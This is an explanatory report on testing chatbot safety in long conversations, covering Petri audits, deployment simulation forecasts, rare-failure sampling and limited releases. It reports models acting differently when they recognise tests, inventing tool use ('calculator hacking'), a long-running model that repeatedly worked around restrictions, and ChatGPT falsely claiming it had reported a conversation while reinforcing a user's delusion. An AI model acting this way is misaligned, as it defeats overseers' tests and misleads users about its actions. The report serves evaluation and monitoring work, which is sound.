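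The risk per turn also appears to grow in the table, from about 0.5% over turns 11 to 30 (a 10% loss) to about 1.1% over turns 31 to 50 (a 20% loss). But each figure is based on only six failures. The usual 95% margin of error on the 69.1% is about 14 percentage points either way, so the developer would need many more long conversations to be confident of a difference.

The average turn of first failure is a poor substitute for the table. It covers only the 16 conversations that failed, so a safer model could have a worse average if its few failures all came early. A developer should separately report how often the model recovered after a first failure, since one bad reply followed by a correction is different from 30 bad replies in a row.

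### What developers run now

In October 2025, two months after admitting that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations, OpenAI reported a test of the problem. It built a set of difficult long conversations from real-world scenarios, choosing those in which a failure was more likely. The published results covered conversations in which users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations" and said the new version of GPT-5 held up better than the previous one as conversations got longer.

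This is good evidence of an improvement, but it is hard to know what the 95% means because the text of OpenAI's post does not define reliability or give the number of conversations or turns. If at least 95% of whole conversations contained no failure, the result is strong. If 95% of replies were acceptable and failures were independent, only about 8% of 50-turn conversations would be free of failure. Real failures tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the share would probably be higher than 8%, but it could still be far below 95%. Neither reading gives a failure rate for ordinary long conversations, because OpenAI chose the cases for their difficulty.

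Anthropic reports multi-turn results separately from single-turn ones in its system cards. In July 2026 it found that Claude Opus 5 behaved about as well as the previous version, Opus 4.8, in multi-turn tests, although some replies about reducing the harm from risky behaviour were too long and detailed. It also introduced multi-turn tests about elections, in which Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline replies than Opus 4.8.

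Anthropic also uses Petri, an open-source tool that automatically generates multi-turn test conversations. It released Petri in October 2025 after trying it on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Anthropic says Petri has since been part of the alignment assessment of every new Claude model. It has now handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

To run a test with Petri, a researcher describes a situation in a short paragraph, such as a user having a manic episode. An auditor model invents the details and plays the user, and the model under test replies. If that model resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 kinds of behaviour, citing the messages that support each score.

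Petri can go back and try again, which makes it good at finding failures but makes its results a poor estimate of how often users would see them. Anthropic says much the same about the scores, which depend on how many of the chosen scenarios could bring out a given behaviour. The scores are more useful for comparing models. In *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic compared models by running 181 scenarios on each with two different auditors and having three judges score each model's 362 transcripts.

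A model may also recognise that Petri is testing it and behave better than usual. To make this less likely, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditor replace implausible messages. Together, these changes typically reduced signs of evaluation awareness by 47.3% on Claude models. But some models overlooked the chance to misbehave once it was better hidden, so a lower rate of bad behaviour did not always mean a safer model. A later addition, called Dish, runs tests with the instructions and software of a real product.

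The problem remains in the newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 32% for Opus 5, that the model internally recognised a test and let this influence a real choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much this changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit results for evaluation awareness.

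Petri's conversations are also shorter than some that have gone wrong. *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the tool, gives a default limit of 30 turns, and going back to try again can split those turns among several shorter branches. Bing's first dark reply to Roose came at turn 16, but its declaration of love came at turn 44. Some of the harmful conversations that Moore and colleagues studied had at least 370 messages, or about 185 turns, before the reply they tested. Allan Brooks, a Canadian man, talked to ChatGPT for three weeks, and it encouraged his belief in a mathematical discovery.

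A developer can raise Petri's limit, but longer tests take much more time and computation. Even with the default settings, the full set of more than 170 scenarios typically takes a few hours. If a conversation runs for 100 turns instead of 30, with messages of the same length, the model has to process about 11 times as much text unless the developer reuses earlier processing.

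## Forecasting a new model's behaviour from real conversations

A developer can also use real conversations to forecast how often a new model will fail. OpenAI has an unreleased model write the next reply in a random sample of recent conversations, then counts the failures. Because the sample represents ordinary traffic, the share of bad replies is a forecast of how often users will see them after release. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation and published its results in June 2026.

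### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete everything after it. What remains is a conversation prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix, using software as close as possible to the real product.
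3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

Suppose someone asked for a birthday message and then for a shorter version, and the random draw picks the second request. The new model reads both requests and the old model's first draft, but nothing the person said afterwards, and writes its own shorter version.

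Using the same grader before and after release makes it fair to compare the forecast with the later measurement, but both rates can still be wrong. If the grader misses half of all failures both times, the two rates can match while both are half the true rate.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, held from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used prefixes from conversations with each model to forecast the next model's behaviour, which gave three sets of forecasts. Each set covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe replies about self-harm, and nine were mostly kinds of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

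The sample left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business customers, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about those groups and conversations.

### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model will first want to know whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts, made by deployment simulation, with OpenAI's main safety test, which uses difficult prompts from conversations that earlier models handled badly. For kinds of harmful content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7.

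Those 13 cases pool all three releases, and only four come from GPT-5.4. Deployment simulation was right in five cases where the difficult prompts were wrong. Three of these concerned extremist content, on which every model had a perfect score with the difficult prompts, so that test could not predict any change. When changes of every size are included, the gap narrows, with deployment simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

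The forecast rates had a median error of 1.5-fold, according to OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

But a developer could also forecast by assuming that the new model's rates will match the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the nine that changed less. Developers don't know before release which categories will change, so they can't use the simulation only where it works best.

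The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for some of the categories.

| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Unsafe replies about self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
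| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. Its real rate was 21 times the forecast. Deployment simulation forecast the rate of lying about tools very well, and that behaviour became three times as common. In the three categories closest to a personal crisis (emotional reliance, delusional beliefs and self-harm), the previous model's rates were slightly better forecasts than the simulation's.

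The average score hardly reflects those three categories. For a forecast rate *p* and *K* failures among *N* real replies, the score is −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]/*N*, and lower is better. It measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right. Some categories have hundreds of failures per 100,000 replies and others have fewer than ten, so errors on the common categories dominate the average. A developer worried about rare harms should look at each category separately.

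To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to prefixes from its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but this one did not, and the mismatch accounted for much of the largest errors. They suspect the mismatch arose mainly because they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since fixed. Without the mismatch, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

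Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. From about 700,000 conversations, they concluded that any new kind must be rarer than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming that the audit catches everything that appears at least ten times. Support for that assumption is limited, because calculator hacking is the audit's only clear success in finding a new fault, and it was caught in hindsight.

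### Which forecasts came before release

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. In its summary, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered", meaning the researchers filed them publicly in advance, but there were several versions of these forecasts.

Williams and colleagues say they registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison. One was a typing error that gave the previous rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made deployment simulation look better than it was.

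| Version of the comparison | Better than the previous model's rates | Better than difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 categories (*p* = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
| 20 April, before seeing the real rates | 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

Here *p* is the probability of an average advantage at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The March forecasts, the only ones available when OpenAI released the model, had no statistically clear advantage over either alternative. The April forecasts are still a fair test of the improved method, because the team had not seen the answers. But the final comparison with difficult prompts depends on a correction made afterwards, and Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation.

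### Whether models recognise the simulation

OpenAI has reported that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced some alignment evaluations. A real conversation with only its last reply replaced should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

Williams and colleagues gathered transcripts of GPT-5.2 replying in real use, in deployment simulation and in conventional tests. A separate copy of the model then read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. The copy labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% in the conventional tests. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled, people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

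The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or about its overseers.

| Measure | Real use | Deployment simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning considers how overseers will judge it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

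The zeros in the second row come from tests of ability, such as coding problems, which call for little reasoning about alignment.

On two of the measures, models show noticeably less awareness of being tested in the simulation than in real use. One possible reason, suggested in a comment on Williams and colleagues' forum post, is that models sometimes suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has unexpectedly changed, and these events may be more common in the real product.

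These results are good evidence that real prefixes avoid the obvious clues in conventional tests, such as exam-style questions. They are less informative about the long conversations described in the previous section. The conventional tests were coding tasks, maths problems and staged temptations to cheat or scheme, and none had a simulated user chatting for 50 turns. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations. A new model that reads 50 replies in another model's style might notice the difference.

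### What one new reply can show about a long conversation

Deployment simulation includes long conversations automatically, but how many depends on whether the developer samples turns or whole conversations. In the invented sample of 1,000 conversations used earlier, ten run to 100 turns, so 500 of the 4,700 turns come after turn 50. If the developer draws 100,000 turns at random from such traffic, about 10,600 will come after turn 50, compared with 1,000 if the developer draws 100,000 conversations and replaces only the last reply in each.

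Williams and colleagues sampled individual turns for their ChatGPT forecasts but used final replies in their work with WildChat. Final replies differ from other replies because people often end a conversation when they are satisfied or have given up.

Even 10,600 late replies are too few to measure a rare fault. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in about 32 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, 10,600 replies would contain about three cases, and 1,000 would usually contain none. Williams and colleagues report one rate per category across all turns, so their results don't show whether the forecasts were less accurate late in a conversation.

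A bigger sample would not change the fact that the new model writes only one reply in each simulated conversation. Suppose it flatters people slightly more than the old model does. At turn 60 of a simulation, it reads 59 of the old model's less flattering replies and may continue in the same tone. After release, it will read 59 of its own, each a little more flattering than it should be. If the model imitates its earlier replies, its flattery will grow over the conversation, and the simulation will miss most of that growth. When the old model has already spoiled the conversation, the simulation can make the opposite error, as tests on real transcripts generally can, and make the new model look worse than it would be after release.

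Williams and colleagues have some evidence on the size of this effect. They compared GPT-5.4's replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations with its replies to prefixes from its own, using the same software for both. Failure rates differed by at most about 2.5-fold in any category. This difference includes any effect of GPT-5.4's earlier replies and of any change in who was using ChatGPT and what they asked.

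This is reassuring about ordinary traffic, but averaging over all turns can hide a large effect in long conversations. Suppose that in the invented example the forecast rate is the same at every turn, but the new model's own earlier replies make failures five times as common after turn 50. Because 10.6% of turns come that late, the overall rate would be 1.4 times the forecast, which is within the method's typical error.

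The same averaging weakens their preliminary finding that simulating several turns brought no meaningful gain. They give no figures for it, and an improvement confined to late turns would hardly change a rate averaged over all traffic. The extra turns also need a simulated user, whose unrealistic behaviour could cancel out any gain.

The real rate of emotional reliance was three times the forecast. Behaviour seems most likely to worsen gradually in this category, so the gap fits the idea that the simulation misses harm that builds up over many replies. The evidence is weak, though, because calculator hacking had a much larger error and has no obvious connection with long relationships. Differences between the two sets of prefixes never exceeded about 2.5-fold, so they can't explain the whole threefold gap.

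Once the new model has some real users, a developer could test the idea directly by repeating the comparison of old and new prefixes separately for turns 1 to 10, 11 to 50 and beyond 50. If the gap between old and new prefixes grew with turn number, the single-reply forecast would be missing something in long conversations. Before release, the best substitute is to have a simulated user continue some of the long conversations.

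Old conversations also can't include uses that the old model didn't support. People may have longer conversations with a model they enjoy more, and they will give different tasks to one that can work for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new failures that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had missed, found during limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks.

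### Long tasks with tools

In long sessions where a model writes code or edits files, the new model may run a command that the old one never ran, so there is no recorded result for it. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

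A separate judge then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. The judge wrongly chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time, close to guessing, when it had all of it. The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might notice flaws that this one missed.

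OpenAI has since made the method part of its routine. The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour based on internal Codex traffic. *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

### Finding failures too rare to sample

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a behaviour occurs once in 200,000 replies, a sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing no case. A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. At ChatGPT's July 2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, such a failure would happen about 1,800 times a week.

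Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then weighting the results to correct for the imbalance, as in a test that oversamples long conversations. Statisticians call this stratified sampling.

Length is a convenient way to divide the traffic. Suppose, in the invented example, that 0.01% of replies up to turn 50 fail and 0.1% of later replies fail. The true overall failure rate is then 0.894 × 0.01% + 0.106 × 0.1%, or about 0.02%.

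| Sample of 100,000 turns | Failures expected up to turn 50 | Failures expected after turn 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn evenly from all traffic | 9 | 11 |
| Half from each group | 5 | 50 |

If the developer drew half the sample from each group, the estimate for late turns would rest on about 50 failures instead of 11, and its typical error would fall from about 31% to 14%. The overall estimate would be barely more precise, because the sample would contain fewer early turns. Oversampling long conversations is therefore worthwhile mainly for studying long conversations themselves.

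To oversample risky conversations, the developer needs a way to spot them. OpenAI has a sampler called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out "high-value data for evaluation". Correcting for the oversampling works only if the developer knows how likely each conversation was to enter the sample, and if every conversation had some chance. If a classifier discards every conversation that looks harmless, the sample will miss failures that begin with a harmless-looking question.

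Another approach keeps the prompt the same and oversamples bad replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 313 harmful requests. The model gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests. When it gave a single reply to each, always choosing the most likely next word, it replied harmfully to 1.6%.

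To avoid generating so many replies, Angell and colleagues sample from an unsafe version of the model, which they make by altering its internal activations. They weight each harmful reply by the probability that the original model would have written it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. If the unsafe version was 100 times as likely to write a particular reply, that reply counts as one-hundredth of a failure. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies, and could measure a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

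In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe variant of the model they test, the small Qwen 3 4B, and report a similar saving.

A developer could use these methods to estimate the chance of a dangerous reply at turn 80 of a particular conversation. Outsiders usually can't, because the methods require access to the model's internals or to a less safe version of it. The developer would also need many different conversations, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

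### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Researchers outside the companies rarely have access to recent private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. To test this substitute, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 replace the final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

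WildChat can also reveal a fault that did not exist when people wrote the conversations. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in real use. Outside researchers usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which makes deception harder to recognise. When the grader could not see the reasoning, Sheahan and Carroll's average error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Accuracy fell much more when the task was to detect concealed uncertainty.

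The forecasts were worst for faults connected with tools and long tasks. In six such categories, Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat has few conversations of this kind and few long ones. If the sample had the same lengths as the original collection, only about 3,700 of the 100,000 final replies would come after turn 10. The average error of 2.44-fold is therefore weak evidence of whether WildChat can predict failures at turn 50. Sheahan and Carroll call for newer public collections with long contexts, tools and several sessions per user.

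They also used WildChat to compare companies. Fifteen models from four companies replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 marked any behaviour in the replies that it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published Petri results. The two rankings of those eleven were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.973 and the same order in 53 of 55 pairs.

This agreement is surprising because Petri tests for serious misbehaviour, such as deception and resistance to oversight, while most WildChat conversations are brief and ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and do not know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, may largely determine Petri's overall scores, in which case the agreement is weak evidence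 about rare and serious failures.

The judge could have favoured OpenAI's models because it was also made by OpenAI. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. The range of models tested is probably a bigger concern. Both measures improved across successive generations of models, and as with the Chinese safety benchmark, a high correlation across all of them may not hold among the best few.

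Researchers could test the two explanations by ranking only models of similar overall quality, using only Petri's most serious categories. If the WildChat ranking still matched, short public conversations would be an easy way to compare models even on behaviour that those conversations rarely contain.

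## Limited release and monitoring as a form of testing

The tests described so far start from something the developer already has, such as a script, a simulated user or an old conversation. Some real conversations will resemble none of these. To find them, a developer can give the new system to a limited group of users, watch how they use it, and fix what goes wrong before everyone else gets access.

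Microsoft defended the limited preview of Bing chat as a form of testing in *The new Bing and Edge*, a post of 21 February 2023. The company told users that long, intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing", and that it was testing in the open with a limited group "precisely to find these atypical use cases". Six days earlier, it had thanked people for testing the limits of the chat and mentioned "a few 2 hour chat sessions".

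This claim is more modest than Kevin Scott's remark to Roose that some things would be impossible to discover in the lab. Testers can hold a two-hour conversation in a lab, but it's much harder for them to guess what people will want to talk about for that long.

### What a small group can find

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong in a way that nobody thought to test, and that everyone has 20 conversations a month.

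| Stage | People | Conversations in a month | Bad conversations expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | 50 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Limited release | 10,000 | 200,000 | 2 | 86% |
| General release | 10 million | 200 million | 2,000 | Almost 100% |

The failure will probably occur during the limited release, but the developer still has to notice it. If only one person in ten reports a bad conversation and nobody reads the logs, the chance of hearing about it that month falls from 86% to about 18%.

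The release also has to last long enough. Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT lasted three weeks, so a one-week preview would have ended before it did. The developer also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update in April 2025 were a kind of limited release, but the company missed the flattery because it was measuring whether users liked the replies.

### The complaint of November 2022

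Microsoft had already tried an earlier version of its chatbot on real users. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sidney. In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, Willison (2023) recognised the same arguing and gaslighting that Bing's users were reporting in February 2023.

According to The Decoder, the trouble began when Gupta told the chatbot that Sophia, a humanoid robot, was superior to it. When Gupta threatened to report its rudeness, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed".

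Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, notes that Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic and that Microsoft did not comment on them. But a Microsoft spokesperson did confirm that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models, and that the company began testing the feature in India in late 2020. Digital Trends reported that the trial may also have included Indonesia.

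If the complaint is genuine, Microsoft could have learned before the February preview that its chatbot could turn hostile. The complaint supports testing in use, because Gupta was an outside user who encountered the fault in a trial more than two months before the preview. It doesn't show that internal testers would have found the problem by themselves. But the complaint seems not to have reached anyone who acted on it. Ben Schmidt, the designer who found the forum thread, said that the Microsoft representative who answered it "has no idea what's going on". A tester who had read the thread could have tried to reproduce the fault in minutes by praising a rival robot and threatening to complain.

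The complaint is weaker evidence about long conversations. In Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, the editor Daniel Rubino linked it to prolonged chats, but the comparison and the threat explain the insults at least as well. Rubino concluded that Microsoft either did not know how its chatbot behaved or was negligent in releasing it. Ignorance is plausible, because support staff in a large company may know about problems that the developers never hear about.

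### Risk to people who did not agree to it

Testing on users exposes them to risks they may not have agreed to. Bing's preview users had joined a waitlist, so they knew they were trying an unfinished product. But they had signed up for a search engine, and probably few expected insults or a declaration of love. The chatbot could also harm people who hadn't signed up. Arvind Narayanan complained that it sometimes defamed people, who might never have heard of the preview.

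Defenders of limited release can reply that somebody always has to use a system first, and that a small release exposes fewer people than a general one. In the table above, the limited release leads to about two bad conversations in a month, and the general release to 2,000. A developer that finds and fixes the fault in the first month prevents nearly all of the harm.

This is a good reason to prefer a limited release to a general one, provided the release stays small and the developer can reverse it. Bing's preview grew to more than a million people in about two weeks. On the same assumptions, a group of that size would have 200 bad conversations a month. Reversing a release also doesn't undo its effects on users, who may, for example, have quit a job on the chatbot's advice.

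The argument also doesn't justify releasing a system with a fault that the developer could have found more safely. If an internal tester can find a problem in an afternoon, leaving it for users to find exposes them to unnecessary risk.

### How to run a limited release

The developer should settle five matters before anyone gets access:

1. Who takes part. The group should grow in steps and include people who have long personal conversations, not only enthusiasts who like new software. Microsoft required preview users to sign in and kept child accounts out. That protected children, but it also meant that the preview could reveal little about how the chatbot treated them.
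2. What to log. Besides the turn number and context length of every reply, the developer needs to record the model version, any filter that stepped in, and which sessions belong to the same person.
3. What to review. Programs can read everything. People should read a random sample, a separate sample of the longest conversations, and the complaints.
4. What triggers a pause. For the worst harms, one confirmed case may be enough. For more common faults, the developer should fix a number in advance, when nobody is yet under pressure to explain it away.
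5. Who decides. This person should be able to stop the release without the agreement of the team that wants to launch it.

Forecasts from replayed traffic can help developers set the number of cases that triggers a pause. If the forecast for a fault is 1 in 100,000 replies and the group receives 500,000 replies a week, the developer should expect about five cases a week. If the forecast is right and cases occur independently, only about one week in 180 will have 12 or more, so 12 is a reasonable trigger. If the true rate is three times the forecast, as it was for emotional reliance in GPT-5.4, the count will reach 12 in about 82% of weeks. Clustered failures would make false alarms more common, so counting affected conversations or users may be better than counting replies.

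Fixed categories can't catch a fault that nobody has named, so OpenAI also has a model read conversations and explain what seems wrong. In one example, a user wanted help rewriting a message that asked someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The assistant had earlier warned against asking for money, but it wrote a polished request anyway.

### A pause, new tests and restored access

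OpenAI followed much of this procedure in 2026 with a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. It first gave the model to a limited group inside the company and monitored the work. The model repeatedly worked around restrictions, a behavior that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI then paused access.

The company turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and trained the new model to retain them better. It built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of the model's actions, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to something the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it.

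OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had not seen any serious attempt to get around the safeguards succeed.

This is strong evidence that limited use can reveal what tests miss, because earlier tests had missed the behaviour. The evidence that the repairs work is weaker, because OpenAI gives no counts, it replayed incidents it already knew about, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay. OpenAI also doesn't say who ordered the pause or whether it had set a trigger for one beforehand.

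The users in this case were OpenAI employees, who could recognise a fault and knew whom to tell. Someone who believes a chatbot has helped them make a great discovery is unlikely to report the conversation as a failure.

### What OpenAI's classifiers found in Allan Brooks's transcripts

ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. He believed this for most of May 2025. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that the conversation lasted more than 300 hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission and read more than a million words.

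Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, wrote that OpenAI's own safety tooling "repeatedly flags" ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This does not mean that an alarm went off at OpenAI in May. Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, makes the order of events clear:

- In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released a set of classifiers for studying emotional well-being in ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI called the work a first step and did not commit to using the classifiers on its live product.
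- In May, Brooks had his conversation.
- Afterwards, Adler ran some of the classifiers on parts of the transcripts, and published the results on 2 October.

In one sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI was running any such classifiers in May, and Adler's remarks suggest different answers. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* quotes Adler as writing that the signs were there "if someone at OpenAI had been using the safety tools", which suggests that nobody was. Adler later told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", which could mean that a signal existed and nobody acted on it. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion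 that, two months before the conversation, OpenAI had tools that could have flagged it.

The percentages would be easier to interpret with a comparison, because a classifier for agreement may also flag many harmless replies. Even so, long conversations are easier to monitor. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of ordinary replies and correctly flags 85% of replies in a delusional conversation. A single flag would be almost useless. But after 100 replies, the ordinary conversation would have about 10 flags and the delusional one about 85, so a threshold of 50 would easily separate them. Real conversations would be harder to separate, because the classifier might flag replies throughout a role-play or a long pep talk.

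The human checks failed as well. When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he asked it to report the conversation. ChatGPT said it had, and that people would review the case, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't report conversations. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact" and offered the full transcripts. The team replied by explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him.

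OpenAI's leaders had received hints even earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March 2025 the chief executive, Sam Altman, and others received an influx of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. As with Gupta's forum post, users were volunteering the evidence, and the company needed someone who could recognise it.

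Zeff also describes a proposal by Adler. Once a company has recognised one complaint, it could search its conversations for similar ideas, rather than particular words, to find other people in the same situation who had not written in.

OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. The company said it had since strengthened the safeguards, begun encouraging breaks in long sessions, and improved ChatGPT's replies to people in distress.

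### Carrying warning signs forward

A request can look harmless unless the model knows what the same person said an hour or a week earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes two changes meant to address this. The company trained ChatGPT to give more weight to warning signs from earlier in the same conversation. It also introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry such signs into later conversations.

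A separate model writes the summaries. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. With a summary in its context, ChatGPT can respond more cautiously, for example by calming the situation or withholding dangerous details.

OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in difficult test conversations, and published these improvements:

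| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI does not give the rates before and after, but the 50% figure implies that ChatGPT had been giving the intended response in at most two-thirds of these long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If the figure is a relative increase, any higher starting rate would have risen above 100%. If it means 50 percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%. The test cases were deliberately hard, so these limits do not apply to its rate with real users.

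In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a mistake in a summary carries over into the person's next conversation. For example, the assistant could treat someone who had been researching a crime novel as suspicious, for reasons they can't see. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without summaries.

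The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Brooks's conversation was about mathematics and saving the world, so it might not have led to a summary.

### A test by outsiders

People outside a company can check its product after release by using it. Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on digital media, did this with ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings and safeguards for users aged 13 to 17 that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026. The group's Youth AI Safety Institute had not been able to test the new mode by then. But it had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, so it could repeat those prompts and compare the results.

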